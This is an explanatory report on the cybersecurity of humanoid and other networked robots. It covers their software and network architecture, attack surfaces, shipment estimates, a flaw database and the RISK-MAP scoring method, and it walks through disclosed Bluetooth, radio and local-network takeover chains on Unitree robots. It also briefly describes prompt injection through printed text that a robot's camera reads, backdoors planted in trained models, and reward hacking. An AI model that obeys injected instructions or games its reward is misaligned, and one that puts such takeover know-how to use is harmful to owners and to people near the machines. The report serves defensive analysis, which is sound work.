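# The cybersecurity of humanoid and other physical AI robots, and why it lags behind deployment

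## What is inside a networked robot, and where can it be attacked?

A physical AI robot senses and moves in the world while at least partly controlled by a trained model. Examples include humanoids, four-legged robot dogs, wheeled machines with arms, and the household robots that companies have begun selling to private buyers. Each is also a networked computer. It typically runs Linux, connects over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile network, exchanges data with its maker's servers and receives new software from them. Robot cybersecurity means keeping outsiders from misusing that computer, such as by watching through the cameras, copying data or moving the limbs. It draws on the security of phones and office computers, and of industrial control systems, where software also drives heavy machinery.

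Much of what outsiders know about the inside of these robots comes from one humanoid, the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking a G1 apart, copying its file system and recording its network traffic. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, withheld the method of gaining access. Unitree has published its own outline of the system. AGIBOT (2026), another Chinese maker, gives similar detail in the manual for its G2, a 185 kg wheeled humanoid for factories, reception desks and laboratories.

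### From a spoken request to a moving arm

When someone says "bring me the cup" to a G2, four microphones in its head pick up the sound. The software starts a conversation when it detects a wake word or a person looking at the robot for a moment, and speech recognition then turns the words into text. The G1 splits this work between a voice program and a chat program, which both run constantly. Mayoral-Vilches observed the chat program holding open a connection to a server outside the robot, so a request can leave the building before the robot moves.

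Next, a model has to break the request into steps, such as going to the kitchen, finding the cup, grasping it and coming back. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google planner of this kind, which a developer's program calls over the internet. The program streams video, sound and text to the model and gives it a list of actions the robot can perform, such as driving to a point or moving its gripper. The model picks an action from the list, uses the video to judge whether the step is complete, and then moves on to the next. In Google's demonstration, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, fetched popcorn in response to a natural-language command.

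The planner can hand the grasp itself over to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA model that can run on local devices, on the robot's side of the internet connection. Planners and VLA models are both learned controllers, trained models that turn sensor data or instructions into plans or movements.

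Some makers stack several models. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in the company's humanoid. The top layer interprets the scene and language and outputs goals. The middle layer uses the head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions to compute a target for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It is a network of 10 million parameters that Figure trained entirely in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

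These designs differ in how much an outsider or a checking program can inspect. If a planner writes out its steps, other software can check them before the robot moves. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that a VLA model that turns images directly into actions may never produce such a plan.

On many robots, these programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a common open-source framework for robot software, running on a messaging standard called DDS. A program publishes data under a named topic, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives it. In Unitree's outline, readings from the motors and the laser scanner arrive through serial cables, and software forwards them to DDS. The education version of the G1 has two computers. One runs Unitree's own motion program and is closed to customers, and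 the other is for developers, who can reach the robot's functions through DDS or ROS 2. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 services that a master program launches in order, starting with networking and updates and ending with the movement controller, the arms and the voice programs.

Publishing by topic lets a developer add a program that subscribes to the camera without changing anything else, but it also widens access. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a shorter paper on the G1, the robot's depth cameras, microphones, motion sensor and satellite positioning receiver all publish to DDS topics on the local network. A stranger on that network may be able to subscribe too, depending on whether DDS's optional security features are in use. Outdated software is another weakness. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined in 2025 ran a version of ROS 2 that had lost support in May 2023.

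Once the arm moves, the cameras and joint sensors record the result and the cycle starts again. Liu and colleagues write it as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

Here u is the user's request, m the stored history and memory, and o the raw sensor readings. The software uses these to build s, an estimate of the state of the world, then h, the model's internal reasoning, then p, a plan, and finally a, a command that the robot can execute. The command changes r, the state of the robot, and x, the physical world, and the next sensor readings capture these changes. A small disturbance can grow over many steps of this loop, because a slightly wrong movement shifts the camera's view, which alters the next movement.

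### The connections around the loop

During first set-up, called provisioning, the owner's phone sends the robot a Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. Unitree uses the G1's Bluetooth link mainly for network configuration and "security verification". After set-up, the phone app and the robot communicate through WebRTC, a technology that web browsers use for video calls. The robot sends sound, video, laser scans and motion status to the app, and the app sends control commands to the robot. When the phone and robot cannot connect directly, a relay server passes the traffic between them. Unitree states that the server does not collect or analyse this traffic.

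The maker's cloud also runs a web service that ties each G1 to a user's account, and a separate messaging channel that handles fault reports, software upgrades and the setup of WebRTC calls. Accounts conflict on the G1's telemetry, the status and sensor data that a robot sends to its maker or operator. Unitree states that the robot connects to the cloud only after the user authorises it, and that the operating data it collects does not involve privacy. Mayoral-Vilches reports persistent connections that sent robot state and sensor data to outside servers without explicit consent. The two accounts might partly fit together if Unitree treats linking the robot to an account as authorisation, but that would not settle what the data contains. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from CIIRC at the Czech Technical University, cautions that the direct public evidence rests mainly on two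 2025 studies, both of which came from Alias Robotics.

New software arrives over the network as an over-the-air (OTA) update. AGIBOT's management platform sends the G2 an upgrade command, the robot downloads the package automatically if it has Wi-Fi, and the owner taps a button to install it. Nobody can operate the robot during installation. AGIBOT rightly asks owners to update promptly, because software vulnerabilities can create safety risks, but the update channel also lets one party replace the software on every robot it manages.

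A human operator may also control the robot from a distance, usually with a virtual-reality headset. This is called teleoperation. AGIBOT says the robot sends compressed video to the operator, who sends back control commands. One operator can switch between several G2s. Teleoperation has also reached private homes. Fortune (2025) reported that buyers of NEO, 1X's household robot, would have to let an employee in a headset use its body and cameras for harder chores such as vacuuming. In a test run for a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously.

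### Where an attacker can stand

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send something to it or take something from it. For a robot, it helps to sort these points by where the attacker has to be.

| Attacker's position | What is within reach | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | The maker's servers; any service on the robot that accepts outside connections | No presence near the robot |
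| A cloud account | Whatever the account holder can do, possibly including live video and driving | A stolen password, or a server that does not check whose robot a request concerns |
| The same network | DDS topics, the developer's computer, local app connections | The Wi-Fi password, or control of another device in the building |
| Radio range | Bluetooth set-up; the robot's own Wi-Fi hotspot, if it has one | A phone or laptop nearby |
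| Sight or hearing | Cameras, microphones and laser scanners, and through them the models | A printed sign, a sound or a light |
| Hands on the machine | USB, network and debugging ports; memory chips | Time alone with the robot |
| The supply chain | Chips, open-source code, training data and models, before the robot reaches its buyer | Influence over a supplier |

An attacker can move from one row to another. Someone within radio range may find a flaw that gives root access, meaning full control of the computer's operating system, and then work inside the building's network or use the robot's credentials with the cloud. What an attacker knows also matters. Liu and colleagues distinguish three groups: attackers who can only talk to the robot or place objects in front of it, those who know part of its design, and those who have the model's internal parameters and can use them to compute an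 attack. Anyone can get those parameters if the maker publishes the model.

Two checks guard most of these entrances. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation establishes what that person or device may do. Both are familiar from office computing, but a robot that reads its surroundings also needs them for the text it sees. Liu and colleagues distinguish two attacks that use a sheet of paper. In the first, the sheet carries an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a vision model misperceive what it sees. In the second, the sheet carries plain words, which the camera and the model read correctly, but the model takes them for an instruction. This is an example of prompt injection. Better vision would not prevent it, because the failure is one of authorisation, and the robot should not let a piece of paper on a wall change its task.

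The supply chain is the hardest point of attack for a buyer to examine. A supplier, or someone who has tampered with the supplier's data, can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers design good backdoors to leave ordinary performance intact, so a model that passes its normal tests may still contain one. Honest suppliers pass on flaws too. Mayoral-Vilches lists three CVE entries for drivers and start-up code for the G1's main chip, which many other products also use.

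CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known security flaws. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme, often the product's maker, assigns each reported flaw a number. Most entries also receive a severity score from 0 to 10, which rates how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how badly it would affect a system's data and operation. The basic score doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how likely a person is to get hurt.

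### Security, safety and a moving body

Safety means avoiding injury and damage, whatever the cause, while security means resisting an adversary. Suppose the robot is carrying the cup back and a child is sitting on the kitchen floor. If the vision model misses the child because the light is poor and the robot hits the child, that is a safety failure with no attacker. If the model misses the child because someone has stuck an adversarial patch nearby, a security breach has caused the same collision. Testing the robot only in bad light and clutter does not show whether it can withstand someone who searches for a pattern that fools the model.

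The overlap extends to the safety functions that should prevent the collision. A safety function is a mechanism, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that keeps a machine from injuring people. The G2 has two emergency stops. One is a button on the screen of its wireless terminal, which halts the robot through software. The other is a physical button on the robot's back that cuts power to the motors, and AGIBOT calls it more reliable. The physical button is probably also more reliable against an attacker, since someone who controls the robot's software may be able to block a software command. But a person has to be within arm's reach of the robot to press it.

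Many connected devices have cameras and weak passwords, but a robot is also heavy and can move. At its top speed of 1.5 metres a second, the 185 kg G2 carries about 208 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the same as a 21 kg weight that has fallen one metre. The G2 also carries its sensors from room to room, whereas a hacked doorbell shows only one doorway. It has cameras on its head and wrists, two laser scanners and a mapping function that covers up to 10,000 square metres. CIIRC points out that records of joint positions and distance travelled can be sensitive too, because over time they reveal the layout of a building and the routines of the people in it.

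Factories have traditionally kept powerful robots behind fences to protect workers, and the fences also kept strangers away from the robots. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides humanoid security into seven layers and calls humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities, in hospitals and public venues where anyone can walk up to them. An attacker can often get within radio range, or show a sign to the robot's camera, just by visiting.

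A robot's defences also have little time to act. An email filter can hold a suspicious message for a minute, but a program that checks every joint target in Figure's design has five milliseconds for each one. If the program simply stops issuing commands, a two-legged robot may fall over.

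## How fast are robots being deployed, and how does their security compare?

Makers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids in 2025, depending on the research firm, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The robots' security is harder to measure. Two groups have tried, one with a public database of known flaws and the other with a scoring method called RISK-MAP.

### Counting humanoids

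The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from the market research firm Omdia, at about 13,000 robots shipped (TechNode, 2026). IDC, another such firm, estimated about 18,000. Counterpoint Research reported 16,000, although Robotics and Automation News (2026) described that figure as installations, not shipments. This difference can't explain why Counterpoint's number is higher than Omdia's, because robots have to ship before they can be installed.

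Most of that gap comes from different counts for the smaller makers. Omdia attributes 5,168 robots to AGIBOT and 4,200 to Unitree. Counterpoint gives them market shares of 31% and 27%, or about 5,000 and 4,300 robots. For all other makers combined, Counterpoint counts about 6,700 robots and Omdia only about 3,600.

Estimates for the first half of 2026 span a wider range. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots, according to TechNode (2026), and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the lower Western estimates with a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint also has the latest count, with more than 16,000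 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from early December.

The growth rates look further apart than the counts. IDC reports a rise of 432% from the first half of 2025, Counterpoint reports nearly 300%, and Smart Analytics Global's figures imply about 275%. All three start from a base of roughly 5,000 robots, so a difference of a few hundred in the 2025 count changes the percentage a lot. IDC's figures imply that about 13,300 robots shipped in the second half of 2025, and shipments in early 2026 were a little less than double that.

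Different definitions probably explain some of the remaining gap. Counterpoint includes AGIBOT's G series, whose G2 moves on wheels, and a firm that counted only robots with legs would get a lower total. China's share also depends on the definition. TechNode gives 77.9% from IDC's data, while Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives 95%, also from IDC. The lower figure may be the share of robots shipped to China, and the higher one the share made by Chinese companies. Smart Analytics Global's count is consistent with that reading, since it attributes more than 97% of shipments to Chinese manufacturers.

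If the fourth quarter matches the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000. In August the firm had forecast more than 50,000, and Smart Analytics Global expected 60,000. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 and IDC forecasts more than 750,000.

### Where the robots go

Most humanoids don't yet do factory work. Entertainment, research, education and training-data collection together accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Guiding visitors and helping in shops accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%.

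Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two breakdowns may still describe mostly the same robots, because AGIBOT's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows, and a robot rented to dance can count as either entertainment or commercial use. Factory use is also growing. Groups of G2s now work on production lines for electronics and car parts, and IDC (2026) expected shipments to manufacturing sites to more than triple during 2026.

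Where a robot is used affects who can access it. A robot in a university laboratory usually has a technically skilled owner and is kept behind a locked door. A robot rented for performances passes from customer to customer and may join a different Wi-Fi network every week. According to Eastmoney, parks, shops and other public places, where strangers can get close, accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026.

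AGIBOT and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of the year, by Counterpoint's count. A flaw in software that one of them uses across its models could therefore affect a large share of the world's humanoids. Shipment figures don't show how many of these robots are switched on and connected, which is what would matter to an attacker.

### A database of known flaws

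On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security firm VicOne helped build the database. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example through Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 probably require the attacker to already have some access to the software, such as an account on the machine.

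The robot-specific part is much smaller, at 255 records. An attacker on the network could exploit 167 of these flaws (65.5%) without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a list of proven attacks.

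The 49.8% is best read as a minimum, because a maker can repair a flaw on its own servers without sending owners an update, and may leave no public trace. Repairs to AI software are often easier to see because much of it is open source, while robot makers tend to keep their code closed. Some of the gap between 50% and 90% may therefore come from robot repairs that outsiders can't see. But some of the gap is real. For example, the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE published three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, and reported no solution for any of them. A published fix also protects a robot only after its owner installs it, so the share of robots protected could be lower than the share of flaws repaired.

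Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the percentages but not the group's rules for including records or classifying them as robots or AI software. With only 255 robot records, those rules or a single burst of research could change the results considerably. Surve and colleagues mention that Alias Robotics found 86 vulnerabilities in the controllers of Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms. If the new database included all 86, they would make up about a third of its robot records.

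The number of security flaws recorded for a robot depends on how much researchers study it, which has been a problem for years. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, set up an archive for robot flaws because they found existing catalogues' coverage of robots sparse and biased. According to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, there are now more than 300 humanoid companies worldwide. If a company has no recorded flaws, its robots may be secure, or nobody may have looked for any.

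Counts of recorded flaws may also rise because looking for them has become easier. A researcher at the security firm IOActive (2026) recalls that attacking robots once took specialised knowledge, and describes an AI tool from Alias Robotics that began each assessment with only the product's name and access to the robot. A rise in recorded flaws after 2026 could therefore mean that robots have become less secure or just that they are easier to test.

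VicOne's role also deserves some caution, because a company that sells protection benefits when robots look unsafe. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as "vendor-neutral" and also promotes the firm's own robot security work. The community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of its hacking village. Others can still check the records against the public disclosures they describe, but the judgement about physical safety depends more on who made it.

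### How RISK-MAP scores a robot

Surve and colleagues listed the attacks a humanoid might face and estimated how well its defences would hold, rather than counting known flaws. They searched four academic databases for papers on the security of humanoid, social and service robots, found 530, and kept 89. From these they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers.

| Layer | Attacks | Defences | Example of an attack | Example of a defence |
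|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | Replacing the low-level software of a part | Start-up checks that reject unsigned software |
| Sensing and perception | 5 | 5 | Feeding false readings to a laser scanner | Comparing several sensors |
| Data processing | 4 | 4 | Delaying the calculations that keep the robot balanced | Discarding commands that arrive late |
| Middleware | 4 | 4 | Posing as a program on the robot's message system | Authenticating and encrypting messages |
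| Decision-making | 11 | 7 | Planting a backdoor in a trained model | Rejecting actions outside safe limits |
| Application | 5 | 5 | Using a control interface that has no login | Running only signed task scripts |
| Social interface | 5 | 5 | Giving voice commands that people cannot hear | Filtering sound at the microphone |

Scoring starts with the severity of each attack, which is its likelihood times its impact:

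ωᵢ = λᵢ × ιᵢ

The likelihood λ runs from 0 to 1 and is based on past flaws, threat reports and expert judgement. The impact ι runs from 0 (negligible) to 1 (catastrophic), with 0.8 meaning a risk to people or property. If attack i can't apply to a particular robot, the attack's severity is zero for that robot. For instance, false laser readings can't affect a robot without a laser scanner.

Each defence then gets two ratings, both in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1. One, γᵢⱼ, says how well defence j can stop attack i when it is working fully. The other, μⱼ, says how completely this robot's maker has implemented the defence. Their product is the defence's effective coverage:

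εᵢⱼ = γᵢⱼ × μⱼ

Several defences may help against the same attack. Surve and colleagues assume that these work independently, so an attack gets through only if it gets past every one of them. The total coverage of attack i is therefore

κᵢ = 1 − (1 − εᵢ₁)(1 − εᵢ₂) … (1 − εᵢ,₃₅)

The final score is the average coverage over all attacks, with the severe ones weighing more:

score = 100 × (sum of ωᵢκᵢ) ÷ (sum of ωᵢ)

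Take an imaginary shop robot, three attacks and three defences. The robot has no laser scanner.

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Severity | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending commands without a login | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.531 |
| Showing an adversarial patch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.188 |
| Feeding false readings to a laser scanner | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0, as it does not apply | – |

Two defences help against commands sent without a login. Message authentication is strong (0.75), but the maker has only half implemented it, so it covers 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of the attack. Intrusion detection is moderate (0.5) and also half implemented, so it covers 0.25. Together they cover 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.531. A patch detector rated 0.75, with a minimal implementation of 0.25, covers 0.188 of the patch attack. The score is the weighted average of the two attacks' coverage, 100 × (0.64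 × 0.531 + 0.30 × 0.188) ÷ 0.94, or about 42%.

If the maker then adds a laser scanner with no protection against false readings, the third attack applies again, with a severity of 0.24 and no coverage, and the score falls to about 34%. Surve and colleagues warn that a simple robot can outscore a capable one just because it lacks the parts that an attacker could target, so they advise against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities.

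They applied the full method to three humanoids: Digit, an American warehouse robot; the education version of Unitree's G1; and Pepper, SoftBank's talking robot for shops and reception areas.

| Robot | Score | Relative strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Decision-making | Reward hacking, interference with timing |
| G1 EDU | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Application | Unauthorised access to control interfaces, tampering while running, attacks on models |
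| Pepper | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Application | Replayed messages, flooding the robot with traffic, manipulation of memory buffers |

Reward hacking is an odd entry for a security score because it involves no attacker. It happens when a model in training finds a way to earn its reward without doing the job. For example, a household robot rewarded for activity might spin beside its charger.

The method can also score each layer separately, by running the same calculation with only that layer's defences and scaling the result to between 0 and 5. These scores are probably more useful to an engineering team than a single percentage, because the team can see where to start. The physical layer scored consistently low.

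### How much weight the scores can bear

Surve and colleagues assessed the robots from public datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, without testing them. They may therefore have credited makers for well-documented defences that are badly configured, and missed defences that makers have but did not document.

The plus-or-minus figures don't account for the possibility that the raters were too generous to every defence. They come from 1,000 repeat calculations in which the inputs varied at random by up to 25% either way. The final range is narrow because random errors partly cancel out across dozens of inputs, but errors from consistently generous ratings would all point the same way and would not cancel.

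The assumption that defences work independently is a bigger weakness. In the example above, the message authentication and the intrusion detector might run on the same computer, where an attacker with root access could switch off both. Even if neither is switched off, the detector might catch only the commands that authentication already blocks. Coverage of that attack would then be 0.375 instead of 0.531, and the robot's score would drop from 42% to 32%. The formula also gives high coverage to long lists of weak measures. Ten fully implemented defences that each stop a quarter of attacks add up to 94% coverage, which is accurate only if they are independent.

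An average score can also hide a serious weakness, because a robot can defend well against 38 kinds of attack and still be compromised by the 39th. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to gain root access to the G1 EDU from Bluetooth range without a password. RISK-MAP had already listed the closest of its 39 categories, unauthorised access to control interfaces, among the robot's weaknesses. But Laflamme's method gave access to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, so its score of 48.9% did not mean it could withstand about half of what an intruder might do.

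Mayoral-Vilches, who took the G1 apart, raises the more basic objection that researchers systematised humanoid security before anyone had gathered the evidence. Much in the work of Surve and colleagues supports this. They cite evidence of false laser readings in self-driving cars, a weakened drone propeller, and altered control settings in factory arms, and in each case infer that humanoids face a similar risk. They also wrote in 2025 that no major cyberattack on a humanoid had been publicly documented.

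Humanoids share many parts with older machines, so a laser scanner that accepts false signals on a car will probably accept them on a robot. Some of the evidence also comes from humanoids themselves. Researchers made a small one fall by disturbing the timing of its balance loop, and others found that Pepper sent camera images and sound over Wi-Fi without encryption. A list of possible attacks also shows where evidence is missing, which taking apart one robot would not. Surve and colleagues found few papers that followed an attack from one layer to another, and few tested defences for the ways people talk and gesture to robots.

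The objection is much stronger against the percentages than against the list of seven layers. The list is a usable checklist even if every severity rating is wrong, but a score of 48.9% depends on measurements that hardly anyone has made. More teardowns would help, ideally by teams without a product to sell.

Neither the flaw database's headline figures nor RISK-MAP covers how a maker treats people who report flaws. The 35 defences do not include a security contact, a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) or a promise to supply updates for a set number of years. Buyers could compare makers on these measures without taking a robot apart, and the measures affect how long a known flaw stays open. Unitree has a bounty scheme, and Laflamme earned $6,700 for the G1 work. Laflamme praised the company's security team for responding quickly and says Unitree released new software for the robot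 on 1 September 2026, five days after the findings came out. The software reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

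## How can an attacker take over a robot from nearby or over its own network?

During Bluetooth set-up, a robot's software has to accept instructions from a phone it has no record of. It then has to change network settings, which normally requires root access. Two attacks on Unitree robots, published eleven months apart, began over this Bluetooth connection. Other researchers gained access through the hand-held remote control or the network inside the robot.

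### UniPwn: three errors in Bluetooth set-up

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an exploit that gives anyone within Bluetooth range root access to Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the chain of design errors behind it.

The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but every unit used the same key, stored in the software. Anyone who extracted it from one robot could send valid set-up messages to all the others, and Makris had already made it public in July. The standard remedy is to give each robot its own key, so that extracting one doesn't expose the others. The robot and the phone can agree on this key during pairing. The owner might type in a code printed on the robot, or press a button on it to allow pairing for a minute.

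The login check added almost no protection. A phone could pass it by encrypting one fixed word with the shared key, which by then anyone could have, so passing didn't prove that the sender owned the robot. In a proper check, the robot sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and the phone signs it with a private key that the owner registered earlier. Because the number changes every time, an attacker can't get in by replaying a recording of an old login.

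After login, the phone sent the name and password of a Wi-Fi network, and the robot's software pasted this text into a command that ran as root. Some characters can end one command and start another, so an attacker could add commands to the text. This is called command injection, and web programmers have had to guard against it for decades. The remedy is to pass the text to the network program as data, separately from the command, and to reject impossible entries, such as a Wi-Fi name longer than 32 bytes. The program should also run with only the permissions it needs to change Wi-Fi settings.

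Fixing only one of these errors would have left the robot vulnerable. If only the command injection had been fixed, a stranger with the shared key could still have moved the robot onto a different Wi-Fi network. If only the shared key had been replaced with separate keys, strangers would have been locked out, but a legitimate user, such as someone renting the robot for a day, could still have gained root access and left software behind. Makris warned that an intruder could install a program that starts with the robot, copies its data and blocks new firmware without the owner noticing. A later update might then never reach an infected robot.

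According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw affected the humanoids' firmware up to version 1.4.4 and the dogs' up to 1.1.8. Unitree's software for both comes from the same code, so one error affected all four models. Makris was also worried that British police in Nottinghamshire had begun testing a Go2.

### UniBLEed: a better key and a missing check

By the time Olivier Laflamme examined the G1 EDU in 2026, each robot had its own key, and a phone needed that key to send it Wi-Fi settings. Laflamme's UniBLEed attack, published in August 2026, still gave an attacker within Bluetooth range root access on firmware up to version 1.5.2.

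*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the Unitree robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. The owner's app sent this copy to the cloud and received the usable key in return. This design is sound if the cloud returns keys only to owners, but *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the server checked only whether the request came from a valid Unitree account, not whether that account owned the robot. Anyone could open an account for free, so an attacker near the robot could obtain its key.

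The key also unlocked the signalling that sets up WebRTC calls with the phone app, but its main use in the attack was to make the robot accept Wi-Fi settings. Laflamme found an error much like UniPwn's in the set-up script, which copied the settings into a configuration file without neutralising special characters. An attacker could therefore make the robot join the attacker's own hotspot.

Root access came from a memory error called a buffer overflow. A network name can arrive over Bluetooth in several pieces, and the program that collected them stored them in a fixed amount of memory without checking whether they fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including an entry that determined which function the program would run later. Because the program ran as root, the attacker's command did too. A length check would have prevented this, as would a programming language that checks such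 limits automatically, such as Rust. Running the Bluetooth program without root access would have limited the damage.

Linux makes such attacks harder by loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses. To find the right address, Laflamme used a separate flaw, CVE-2026-76639, which also gives root access by itself to someone on the robot's local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) traces it to three weaknesses:

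- A gateway passed messages from the network into DDS without a login.
- Any program on the robot could read a fixed encryption key.
- The chat program accepted uploaded files without checking their names.

A file name can include a path to another folder, so an attacker could place a file where another service would run it as root. The usual fix is for the program to ignore the sender's file name and choose its own. The other service should also run only scripts with a valid signature, and the gateway should require a login.

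Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026. The change stopped attackers from getting the keys to other people's robots this way, and owners didn't have to install anything. The errors on the robot itself remained. The Hacker News notes that the attack could still work for someone whose account was linked to the robot or who already had its key. This could matter for rented, shared and second-hand robots, if a previous user kept the key and it still works.

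The firmware released on 1 September, which Modern Robotics & A.I. identifies as version 1.5.5.0, reportedly blocks the rest of the chain. But on 11 October, HOL, a security software vendor, still listed no fixed version for the Bluetooth flaw, so an owner who looked up the flaw might not have learned about this update.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10, partly because the attack is complicated. It lists the effects on other systems as "none", even though Laflamme had used one hacked G1 to attack another.

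### Can one robot infect the next?

Both attacks might be turned into a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. For UniPwn, the researchers inferred this from how the attack worked. They told IEEE Spectrum that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically, but the demonstration they published only made a robot reboot.

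Laflamme tested the robot-to-robot attack on two G1s in one room, before the cloud stopped releasing other robots' keys. The test showed that a G1 has the radio and software it needs to attack another G1, but not how far an infection would spread through a warehouse with walls, many other Bluetooth devices and robots on different firmware versions. A worm keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average before someone cleans it, and a test with two robots can't measure that.

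UniPwn was probably the better basis for a worm, although the evidence for UniBLEed is stronger. All units shared one key, so a robot infected through UniPwn could have attacked its neighbours without an internet connection. UniBLEed needed Unitree's cloud to unlock a new key for each robot, so Unitree could have noticed one account requesting dozens of keys and blocked it. Unitree's July fix also broke the exact method that Laflamme tested.

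How far an infection could spread also depends on where the robots are. A single G1 in a university laboratory may never come within Bluetooth range of another. Robots that a rental company stores together between events would be much more exposed, and they might then carry an infection to different buildings.

### The remote control and the punching robot

The G1 can also take commands from a hand-held radio remote. In December 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg, three researchers from the security firm DARKNAVY showed that people other than the operator could use this link. *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, lists the radio link, Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi among the ways to hijack a Unitree humanoid from nearby.

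According to heise's *39C3*, the radio link had no encryption. The main obstacle was a two-byte identifier, which has only 65,536 possible values, so the researchers could try them all. In a recorded demonstration, they steered a G1 without touching it or knowing its pairing password. To fix the flaw, the remote and the robot would need to agree on a secret key when they are paired, and the remote would need to sign and number each command so that nobody could forge or replay one. Unitree told the researchers it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, probably because the existing radio parts can't do the necessary calculations.

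heise repeats the team's figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold. That is hard to reconcile with Omdia's count of 4,200 humanoids of all models that Unitree shipped in 2025, so the number of robots with this flaw is probably much lower.

The same team's work led to a story that circulated in late 2025, in which a hacked G1 struck a mannequin at a security conference in Shanghai. Two established outlets support most of the story, but they report parts of it as separate events. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, in which Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist.

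The test dummy appears in heise's account of the Hamburg talk, where a G1 punched it on hearing a code word. The researchers had first spent two weeks working out how the robot's motion software operated and altering it. That demonstration shows what a modified robot can do, while the one for Yicai shows a quick takeover. Neither report mentions a conference in Shanghai, so the popular version's setting remains unconfirmed.

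Xiao told Yicai that the takeover has two stages. The attacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller to command the motors directly. The second stage is more dangerous because any limits on movement in the normal control software may no longer apply.

### How programs find each other on the internal network

An attacker who reaches the robot's internal network may not need a flaw like these. DDS, which carries messages between the programs on many robots, has no central server that decides who may join. When a program starts, it announces itself to a group address on the local network where other DDS programs listen. The programs then exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to, and the type of data in each. When a publisher and a subscriber match, they start exchanging data directly.

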